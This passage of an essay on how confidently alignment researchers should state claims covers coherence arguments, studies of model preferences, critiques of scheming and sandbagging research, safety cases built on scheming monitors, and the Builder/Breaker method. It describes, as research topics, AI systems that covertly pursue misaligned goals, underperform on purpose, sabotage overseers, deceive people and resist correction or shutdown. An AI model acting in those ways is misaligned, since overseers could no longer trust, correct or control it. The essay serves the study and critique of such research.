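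Lakatos accepted much of this. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not instructions about which one to join. He thought researchers could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admitted its poor record and did not deceive themselves about the risk. He added that journals could reject their papers and funders could refuse them money.

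The reply makes commitment compatible with honesty, but it doesn't justify overclaiming. Lakatos lets supporters keep working on a claim against the evidence only if the public record of how the claim is faring stays accurate. A researcher who states more confidence than she has falsifies that record, which her editors and funders need to decide when to stop supporting her.

Fleisher's Inertia requirement raises Feyerabend's question again. Suppose Ellie values endorsing a theory at 10 times its probability, and picks one with a probability of 0.4 over a rival with 0.3. If endorsing it doubles its multiplier to 20 and the rival stays at 0.3, she should keep it until its probability drops below 0.15. If the multiplier rises to 50 instead, she should keep it until its probability drops below 0.06. The stopping point therefore depends on the size of the bonus, and either increase could count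 as "significant". A researcher could make Fleisher's account much safer by choosing the stopping point before the evidence arrives.

### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

A long-running dispute in alignment shows how hard it is to tell useful commitment from mere protection. It concerns the claim that sufficiently capable agents must act as expected-utility maximisers. An agent fits this description if its choices look as though it has assigned a number U to every outcome and picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the description fits exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

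- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Alignment theorists argued that capable agents would satisfy the axioms because violating them is costly. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have what it started with, minus three pennies. People call this a money pump, and call arguments of this kind coherence arguments. If these arguments work, it will be hard to build a capable AI system that does not pursue some goal relentlessly.

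Lakatos's terms fit the dispute well, though the participants did not use them. The hard core is the claim that capable agents maximise expected utility. The protective belt contains assumptions about what counts as an outcome, a resource or a preference. The positive heuristic is to take any agent that seems to violate the axioms and look for a way to pump money out of it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the claim might be empty. Any behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function. Even a robot that twitches forever does so if the function assigns 1 to the complete history of the world in which the robot does exactly that and 0 to every other history. A defender who allows such functions can explain away every counterexample, just as a chemist can make any atomic weight a whole number of units by choosing a small enough unit, but can no longer use the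 claim to predict anything about AI.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah with a more modest claim. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states that the arguments do not show that advanced AI must be coherent, but do suggest some pressure towards coherence in systems that are already slightly goal-directed. This weaker claim is an improvement because researchers could in principle measure such a pressure, although any "non-zero" amount would satisfy the claim.

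### The Ngo–Yudkowsky exchange

Later in 2021, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, argued in an online chat about what could count against the theory. Yudkowsky defended it, and Ngo asked for successful predictions. Ngo argued that a theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed this one to be should have helped explain unexpected things. He said scientists use advance predictions because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know.

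Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions are so basic that they look like common sense: people want some things more than others, think some events likelier than others, and combine the two when they act. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. He also asked what prediction Ngo would expect from so simple a theory if it were true. The question is fair, and Ngo did not really answer it by replying that deeper theories make more and stronger predictions. But the common-sense predictions don't support the theory much either, because they fit a creature that weighs its desires roughly and inconsistently about as well as they fit a maximiser.

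At other points Yudkowsky was clearly protecting the core. When Ngo mentioned people's instinct not to kill, which does not seem to aim at any outcome, Yudkowsky called it "a defect of human reflectivity about their consequentialist structure". On this view, people who follow the instinct are still steering towards outcomes without realising it. That could be true, but he offered no observation that would distinguish hidden steering from no steering, so his reply explained away a counterexample without adding content.

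Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's earlier arguments about AI systems improving themselves had missed how far ordinary deep learning would go. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments were sound but that other things had happened first. Ngo then observed that Yudkowsky's present conclusions also depended on the premise that no other development would again make the theory less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should state such premises explicitly. This exchange was useful because it let critics challenge an auxiliary assumption that had been hidden.

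Yudkowsky also predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, and will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. He hedged the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly", but it could still turn out to be false.

A reader who defended the theory afterwards offered a sharper prediction, about bacteria. Suppose a bacterium can turn chemical A into B and B back into A, and each step uses up energy. The theory implies that we can assign values a, b and e to A, B and the energy, such that the bacterium suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. If it ran both reactions at once, we would need

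a + e ≤ b and b + e ≤ a.

Adding these gives 2e ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything, so the bacterium should switch one reaction off. If biologists found it running both, the reader would expect them to discover some unnoticed benefit, and would count it heavily against the theory if they looked and found none. Lakatos wanted supporters to treat anomalies this way, defending the theory with a new prediction that could fail. The result would still be evidence about bacteria, though, and one could accept it while doubting that future AI systems must be maximisers.

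Nothing in the exchange suggests that Yudkowsky was overclaiming on purpose, so the dispute is evidence about commitment rather than feigned confidence. He said he would be far more confident if this were a matter of thermodynamics, and that without detailed advance predictions he says it "sure looks like X".

### "There are no coherence theorems"

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument itself in a post called *There are no coherence theorems*. In his reconstruction, the argument starts from theorems that supposedly show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy would. The argument concludes that advanced agents will be representable as maximisers, because they will avoid such strategies. Thornley objected that no such theorems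 exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, for example, establishes what follows from the axioms, but not that an agent loses anything by violating them.

The weak point is the assumption that preferences are complete. Imagine an agent that has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none if one of them becomes £10 cheaper, so it isn't indifferent. It might swap Rome for Oslo, and then Oslo for the same Rome holiday at £10 more, leaving it worse off than when it started. But Thornley pointed out that it can avoid this, without completing its preferences, by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Rome, it would refuse the more expensive Rome holiday.

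About a year later, Thornley described two main replies. Some people said that by "coherence theorems" they had only meant theorems relevant to coherence, which defended the phrase but did not fix the argument. Shah gave a more substantive reply. He and Thornley agreed that the Complete Class Theorem applies to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, and Shah thought that leaving out this condition was a harmless slip. Thornley disagreed, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Like Beta's restriction of Euler's formula to convex polyhedra, Shah's correction gives a true theorem but sets aside the cases in dispute.

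Thornley left open the possibility that future AI systems will maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that agents that do not could still be dangerous. He also proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they let people shut them down. Roughly, an agent with no preference about when it is shut down has no reason to give anything up to prevent it.

This outcome partly supports the case for strong claims. Because the claim was worded with "must", it could be refuted precisely, and the refutation led to a new line of research. But Thornley thinks safety researchers had not considered incomplete preferences as a solution sooner plausibly because they accepted coherence arguments and assumed that agents with such preferences were not viable. If he is right, commitment to the core had kept researchers from seeing a possible safety method.

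Defenders have since made the claim more precise. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth, considers an agent in a deterministic world and assigns value only to the agent's final state, which blocks Shah's use of complete histories. If the agent ends in X when it could have reached Y, and in another case ends in Y when it could have reached X, it cannot be maximising any function that ranks one above the other. The claim now rules out some behaviour, but only for agents that care about nothing except their final state.

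### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes. In free-form questions, the largest models chose the option they valued most over 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues were studying the models' values rather than testing Yudkowsky's forecast, but the trend is in the direction he predicted. It is probably the best evidence so far that his side of the dispute is progressive.

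It is much weaker evidence on completeness, the axiom Thornley attacked. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not report that they had no preference, yet Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive and consistent answers as a sign of completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the human choices that developers use in training, because forced answers can make a fully rational person look less than rational. A better test would find pairs on which a model is evenly split and then slightly improve one option. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option, whereas a model with incomplete preferences may stay split.

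There is also some doubt about whether these preferences affect models' behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models made coherent choices, with fitted utilities predicting 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference either.

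When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, and when success would fund something harmful, quality fell. So the null result is not due to insensitive judges or to models already working at their limit. It counts against treating a coherent ranking as a set of goals that drives everything a model does, but the ranking may still guide direct choices, as Mazeika and colleagues found.

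A commenter on *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a LessWrong post, suggests that powerful agents might be approximately well described as maximisers without having an explicit utility function that they pursue from the moment they are turned on. The 2025 results give some support to the approximate description, for choices, and the 2026 results make the stronger claim, that agents have such a function, less likely for the models tested. Defenders can reply that the theory was not about these seven models, which did not include the most capable ones available. That reply only shields the theory's core claim from refutation unless they also say in advance how capable a model has to be before its preferences affect its performance.

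## The view that claims should not outrun their evidence

Defenders of commitment worry that researchers will give up on good ideas too soon, while people who hold the third view worry more about everyone who has to rely on what researchers say. They think a claim should sound only as certain as its support warrants. This rule still allows work on improbable ideas, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed in the 1950s.

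### Supplying probabilities

Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements. He held that they accept and reject hypotheses, and that since evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, and that scientists should supply probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them.

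Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Someone should use the batch if

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

where p is the probability that it is safe, G is the benefit if it is safe and L is the harm if it is not. Suppose tests put p at 0.99. A vet who is inoculating monkeys, and counts the harm as 10 times the benefit, needs p to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. A doctor who is inoculating children, and counts the harm as 1,000 times the benefit, needs p to be above 0.999. The vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. If the scientist simply announces that the vaccine is safe, the doctor will go wrong, and if the scientist announces that it is unsafe, the vet will. If the scientist says "99 per cent", both can choose correctly.

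Jeffrey thought the point applied even more strongly to scientific laws, because people use them in so many decisions. It also applies to conjectures about AI. Suppose a theorist gives a conjecture a probability of 0.2. A colleague might think it worth a week's search for counterexamples at anything above 0.05, while an AI company might want 0.9 before relying on it. If the theorist makes the probability sound like 0.95 instead of reporting 0.2, the colleague will do the same search, but the company will mistakenly rely on the conjecture instead of holding off. Exaggerating could still move the conjecture up a busy colleague's list, but only ahead of conjectures from people who were more candid.

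Nor does a low probability mean that nobody should pursue an idea. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits to some doubt but insists that people should inquire anyway. Jeffrey treated this as a sensible bet. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units and a wasted inquiry costs one, inquiry is worthwhile even with a one in a thousand chance of success, since

0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 1 = 0.001,

which is just above zero. Jeffrey added that faith of this kind is a commitment to a line of action, and does not require anyone to declare that the thesis is true. Marshall and Warren could have given their bacterial theory of ulcers poor odds in public and worked on it just as hard.

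Jeffrey conceded that his positive proposal faced difficulties that might be fatal. One is that textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. Another is Rudner's objection that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey thought this objection one of the weightiest. Jones (2003), in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?*, objects that, whatever scientists ought to do, they plainly do champion theories in their lectures, articles and textbooks.

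But Jones also argues that scientists generally believe the theories they champion, and that the public relies on this when it takes its beliefs from scientists. If so, a researcher who champions a theory without believing it benefits from trust that other scientists have earned, whether or not that counts as deception.

### Navaie's norms for alignment

Navaie argues that alignment needs stricter standards than the rest of AI research because of two asymmetries. First, most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers have to show that nobody, including the system itself, can make it do certain things. Second, most AI researchers report average performance, but in alignment the worst case matters most, and a good average can hide it.

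A claim that a system is safe can far outrun the evidence even when thorough testing goes perfectly. If 1,000 random tests turn up no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails less than about three times in 1,000, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That rate would allow about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way in use as in tests, which a deceptive system would not.

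Navaie proposes eight principles, three of which bear directly on overclaiming. Under these, researchers should match the strength of each claim to quantified support, such as an effect size, a credible interval or a proof. They should keep an up-to-date register of what they do not know. They should separate speculation from fact and label conjectures clearly.

Navaie's pilot survey suggests that practice falls short, as it found no independent checks in any of its ten papers. Four covered training models from human feedback, three covered red-teaming and safety evaluation, two covered interpretability and one covered robustness. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how common such checks are in the field runs from zero to 27.8 per cent. They could be more common than the pilot suggests, but they are unlikely to be routine.

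Nearly all the papers discussed their limitations, but this is only weak evidence against the charge of overclaiming, because Navaie counted any substantive discussion. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, all eight scored zero for uncertainty accounting, which required more than a general discussion of limitations. A reader can finish a long limitations section without learning whether the authors give their main claim a probability of 0.6 or 0.95.

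Neither exercise provides much evidence about conceptual overclaiming. Navaie chose the eight papers for breadth, not at random, and they included no more agent foundations work than the pilot did. The audit also didn't measure whether authors label their conjectures. Navaie's eighth principle includes this duty, but its scoring rules instead cover whether a paper explains how decision-makers should use its results.

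### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) use a historical example to warn against claims that outrun their evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Early results from teaching apes sign language looked spectacular. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson, who raised a gorilla called Koko, declared in 1978 that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man". But the researchers mostly recorded the feats that impressed them, and did not ask how often combinations like "water bird" would turn up by chance.

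Herbert Terrace, who had shared the excitement about ape language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. From the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask for an orange over and over. Terrace published his results in 1979, and the field lost its funding.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and exaggerated interpretations. One famous anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing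 for the model.

Their criticism of a paper on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, is more fundamental. The paper warned governments about sandbagging after finding that models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when instructed to. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result fits a much more ordinary hypothesis, that models tend to follow instructions.

They also anticipate the objection that researchers don't really think current systems are scheming and only fear that future ones will. They reply that this may be true of many or even most researchers in private, but almost all the papers use language that implies otherwise. If they are right, researchers across this literature wrote with more confidence than they had. They give no evidence of what the researchers privately believed, though, and do not accuse anyone of exaggerating on purpose.

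A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it, but argued that the need for control conditions depends on the claim being tested. Measuring how often a model misbehaves requires them, because anyone can get a model to misbehave by telling it to, whereas a single genuine failure is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its specification. This is Popper's logic, and it seems right. A contrived experiment can support the claim that misbehaviour is possible while providing almost no evidence that it is likely.

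Others have defended the contrived settings. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* argues that real deployments are often strange too, because of odd prompts and bugs in the surrounding software. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) grants that the experiments are unrealistic and often lack hypotheses, but still finds the behaviour they reveal concerning, and proposes monitoring real incidents as a remedy. Jha and colleagues agree with the critics and report similar worries about interpretability research, where different metrics and methods have led to different findings.

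Researchers can recommend precautions against scheming without overstating the evidence for it. The most tempting defence of overclaiming is that scheming could be catastrophic, so perhaps researchers should treat any sign of it as proof, so that people act in time. Summerfield and colleagues answer that this invites groupthink and could damage the whole field's credibility. A better answer follows from Jeffrey's argument. If a precaution means losing one unit and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.01. A researcher who thinks the probability is 0.05 can say so and still recommend the precaution.

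The comparison with apes has limits. AI models improve quickly at language, while the apes did not, and Summerfield and colleagues concede that this speed sometimes justifies early, rough reports. But the collapse of the ape studies suggests a danger in overclaiming, even for a good cause. When the strong claim failed, funders stopped paying for research on the weaker claims too.

### Programs called UNDERSTAND

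Researchers can also overclaim without asserting anything, just by choosing a name. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. His example, quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, is a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". Such a researcher has assumed what needed to be shown, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could then be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

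Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests. A high score shows that a system does well on that test, but the name suggests a broader ability. When programs outscored people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell's doubts about what AI could do in 2021 are now out of date, but her point about names holds however capable the programs become.

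In alignment research, a name often implies a claim about a definition that nobody has argued for. A theorist who calls a formula "agency" has implied that it captures agency, and later papers will repeat the word more often than they re-examine the formula. McDermott's test, which replaces a suggestive name with a meaningless one, is easy to apply. If we rename sandbagging "G0034", the paper's main result becomes that models given instruction G0034 follow it. Likewise, a theorem about "agents" should remain interesting when we replace the word with the conditions the theorem assumes.

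Some critics of *Lessons from a Chimp* think its objections to mental language go too far. Strategically deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you believe is false, so anyone who hypothesizes that a model does this must attribute beliefs to it. That justifies using the word "deceive" in the hypothesis, but using it to report the results is justified only if the experiment could distinguish deception from a mistake.

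In the same paper, McDermott wrote that AI researchers were justifiably proud of exploring weird ideas, "because pursuing them is the only way to make progress".

### Results or frames?

A defender of overclaiming might answer that a preparadigmatic field needs not only accurate reports but also someone to persuade researchers to look at the problem in the same way, and that hedged claims persuade few people. John Wentworth has advised newcomers to alignment to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, meaning how they divide up a problem and decide what to ignore. The field has no shared frames yet, and he thinks discussing frames helps create a paradigm.

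Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this gets Kuhn backwards. Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status by being more successful than their rivals at solving a few problems that the whole group has come to see as acute. Kwa infers that a frame becomes the paradigm by producing work that impresses people outside it, rather than through researchers explaining their frames to one another until they settle on an average. He therefore advises researchers to find out which problems the other camps consider important and use their own frames to solve some of them.

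If Kwa is right, overclaiming does little to establish a paradigm, since sounding sure of a frame does not solve anyone's problem. Wentworth's favourite example supports this view. His post *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* describes how Claude Shannon's information theory let engineers work on cable design separately from message encoding. They could trust this separation because Shannon had proved that each problem hardly affected the other.

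But Kwa's advice is harder to follow in alignment than in electrical research. Researchers who disagree about whether alignment means reliable assistants, a healthy society or preventing a takeover may not share any acute problems. A theorist may then have to explain a frame at length before anyone can see why a result matters. Wentworth's advice still applies to that extent, but it doesn't require overclaiming. A commenter on the same post suggested that people who share a frame should acknowledge that they use it because it is useful, not because there is strong evidence that it is correct.

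### Do the same rules suit early conjectures?

Much of the case for proportion comes from work on particular AI systems. Navaie borrows from aviation and medicine, and Summerfield and colleagues from experiments on behaviour. A theorist trying to say what a goal is has no effect size to report and no experiment for anyone to replicate. If theorists had to meet the standards for aircraft before publishing, they would publish almost nothing, and the field would stay confused. Navaie admits that strict requirements might deter exploratory research, and proposes different standards for different kinds of claim:

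| Kind of claim | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Early conceptual work and new hypotheses | Clearly labelled conjectures, a simple register of uncertainties, disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| Empirical claims that steer research agendas | A plan fixed in advance, full reporting of null results, materials for replication |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or adversarial testing, a red-team report, an uncertainty audit |
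| Claims that justify deployment or governance decisions | All eight principles, with exceptions only for documented information hazards |

This answers most of the objection. A theorist at the lowest level can publish a wild idea without replication but must call it a conjecture. That requirement rules out little besides deliberate overclaiming.

The approach is less convincing when a conceptual claim moves up the table. Safety arguments already depend on the concept of "scheming". Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo Research, lists four claims that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) would have to support: that training did not reward scheming, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to scheme, that the model never tried to scheme while in use inside the company, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about scheming.

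These look like four separate safeguards, but all of them depend on the same definition. Suppose that each would miss a dangerous system one time in ten, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all four miss it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system's dangerous behaviour falls outside the definition, in which case all four miss it together. The chance of missing it becomes

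0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.2,

or one in five. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the definition, and better tests of the same concept would barely reduce it.

This could easily happen with scheming. Summerfield and colleagues found that some researchers count harmful behaviour as scheming even when someone instructs the model to do it, some only when the model infers the goal from hints, and some only when nothing in the prompt encourages it. A safety team that uses the narrowest definition could truthfully report no scheming in a model that sabotages its overseers whenever an email hints that it should.

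An overclaim at the start makes this much worse. If the theorist who proposed the definition privately thought it had a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger, but wrote as though the chance were 2 per cent, a safety team that trusted the wording would underestimate the risk tenfold. The theorist may have meant only to provoke colleagues into finding counterexamples, but years later the safety team may have only the published wording to go on. Jeffrey's argument is therefore strongest for conceptual claims, whose authors know least about who will rely on them.

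The second level of Navaie's table covers claims that steer research agendas, but only empirical ones. The claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility influenced alignment research for years, yet it would have stayed at the lowest level because it is conceptual. A better rule would raise the standard for any claim once other people's work depends on it. For a definition, independent verification could mean paying outsiders to look for systems that don't meet it but are dangerous in the way it was meant to capture. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and some of that money could go to testing definitions.

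## The view that a bold conjecture should be labelled as one

Under Navaie's standards, an early idea needs little more than a clear label. On the fourth view, the idea should also be bold, and its author should state an honest credence, often a low one, and say what would refute it. This combines Popper's reason for wanting strong content with Jeffrey's reason for wanting honest probabilities, and the two don't conflict. In practice, though, people may drop the label when they repeat the claim, and they may not bother to work on a claim its author admits to doubting.

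### Builder and breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has a way of working with strong claims that nobody has to believe. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might keep AI aligned and thinking of a plausible story about how it would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) presents this as a game between a Builder and a Breaker, though one person can play both parts. They are looking for a competitive training method that never leads to what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. The game goes roughly like this:

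1. The Builder proposes a training method and claims that it is safe.
2. The Breaker tells a story in which the method produces a misaligned AI, or one that cannot compete with AI trained less carefully. The story has to be plausible but needn't be likely.
3. They add detail to the story. If it contradicts itself or something they know about the world, they discard it. Sometimes they have to write down a new assumption about the world to justify this.
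4. If the story survives, the Builder looks for a method that can handle it, and they start again.
5. They succeed if they reach a precise algorithm that nobody can break, which they then build and test. Christiano also counts it as a success if the failure stories add up to an explanation of why alignment may be impossible.

In Christiano's first example, people train an AI by rating videos of the futures it predicts. The Breaker replies that the AI could hack the cameras and stage a fiction that looks better than any real future. The Builder adds AI assistants to point out what the raters missed. The Breaker then imagines an AI whose model of the world is too complicated to divide into pieces that assistants could check. The Builder tries searching only for models that people can understand, and the Breaker imagines an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. That last story turned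 out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in detail a world that includes the computer itself. But a less extreme version, in which the AI reasons at a lower level than people do, raised the same difficulty.

The Builder's claim is very strong, since one plausible story of how the method fails is enough to refute it. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives this test at 25 to 50 per cent. The Breaker succeeded at first. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to compete, the Alignment Research Center said it could describe a failure for every strategy its researchers had thought of.

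In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski treats the game between Builder and Breaker as cooperative. The Breaker guards against accepting a bad plan, and the Builder against rejecting a good one. The most useful counterexamples rule out many similar plans at once. If the Breaker can find only fiddly technical faults, the plan is plausible enough to be worth making precise. Players also learn which terms they need to define by noticing which ones, such as "agent" and "optimisation", repeatedly cause difficulty.

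Demski points out that the Builder can claim a plan will probably work, rather than that it will work even in the worst case, as long as the argument states its assumptions. Suppose the Builder claims a 95 per cent chance of success based on five independent assumptions. Since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, each assumption has to be about 99 per cent likely, and the Breaker can defeat the claim by showing that one of them has a 5 per cent chance of being false.

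A commenter on Demski's post objected that the game makes researchers assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. If someone suggests rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds, the Breaker says that it might learn to care about the reward process instead. The Builder then invents a complicated scheme to prevent this, when it might be better to find out which training conditions would make it happen. Demski replied that the Builder is free to make that argument. This is true of the probabilistic game, but in Christiano's version the Builder can't answer a plausible story by calling it unlikely. So the objection has more force against worst-case reasoning, where it is easy to slip from "this could happen" to "this approach won't work".

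### A conjecture about coincidences

The Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture is a mathematical example of the same attitude. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes, for example, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. Researchers at the Center made this idea precise in 2023, and Eric Neyman published the resulting conjecture in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

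The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

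- For every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept, meaning V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit. A random function on 3n bits has 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

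(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and each has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that ends in five zeros. We would expect 32 of them to do so, and the chance that none does is about e⁻³², or roughly one in 100 trillion.

For larger n, chance should not produce even one such circuit. The Center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. With n = 20 this gives fewer than e^161,000 circuits, and each would have property P by chance with a probability of about e^(−1,049,000). Yet some circuits do have P, such as one that flips every bit, because it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. Its obvious structure explains the coincidence, and the conjecture implies that, for any circuit with P, a short piece of advice can describe enough structure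 for V to accept the circuit.

The researchers went through several drafts of the conjecture. One used ordinary circuits that always output 1, but many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so there was no coincidence to explain. A verifier could also have passed by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. Another draft, about counting triangles in random graphs, was true for an uninteresting reason. The choice of gates also matters. A reader pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always leaves an input of all zeros unchanged. Such a circuit never has property P, so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

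With a figure of 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that if every "yes" answer to a problem has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, then so does every "no" answer. The Center's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think this is false. At 99 per cent, V only has to detect some structure that could give a circuit property P, without proving that the circuit has it, and V can be wrong about a few random circuits.

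One commenter objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. A researcher from the Center replied that the principle doesn't cover ordinary luck. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. Property P, however, is so unlikely that no circuit should have it by luck. The reply answers part of the objection but doesn't show that every explanation will be short.

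### What would refute it

The conjecture would be false if every V that rejects 99 per cent of random circuits missed some circuit with property P, meaning that no short advice would make V accept it. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a reader argued that nobody could prove such a counterexample, because showing that a whole family of circuits had property P would require a finite proof, which could then serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive refutations, because one could prove that every V misses some circuit without identifying any such circuit.

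Even so, refuting the conjecture without unproved assumptions would be extraordinarily hard, because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. If NP equalled coNP, there would be a perfect verifier that accepted only circuits with property P. Those circuits are far rarer than 1 in 100, so the conjecture would be true. A refutation that assumed some other unproved statement, as complexity theorists often do, is more realistic. Proving the conjecture looks no easier. The Center thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck.

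A researcher can state exactly what would refute a conjecture and still give critics little they can use. The Center has experimented with some small reversible circuits that have property P, and their structure was obvious, but this is little evidence about large ones. Jacob Hilton, also at the Center, said they would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare, which would be easier to show.

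The post is unusually clear about what depends on the answer. The Center hopes to explain why neural networks behave as they do, and Neyman wrote that a refutation might make its researchers lose faith in that hope and change direction. He also allowed that they might have worded the conjecture badly, in which case it could be false for reasons unrelated to explanations. But he didn't say how probable he thought the conjecture was. Readers learn that the Center believes it and that many theoretical computer scientists don't, which is less than the fourth view asks for.

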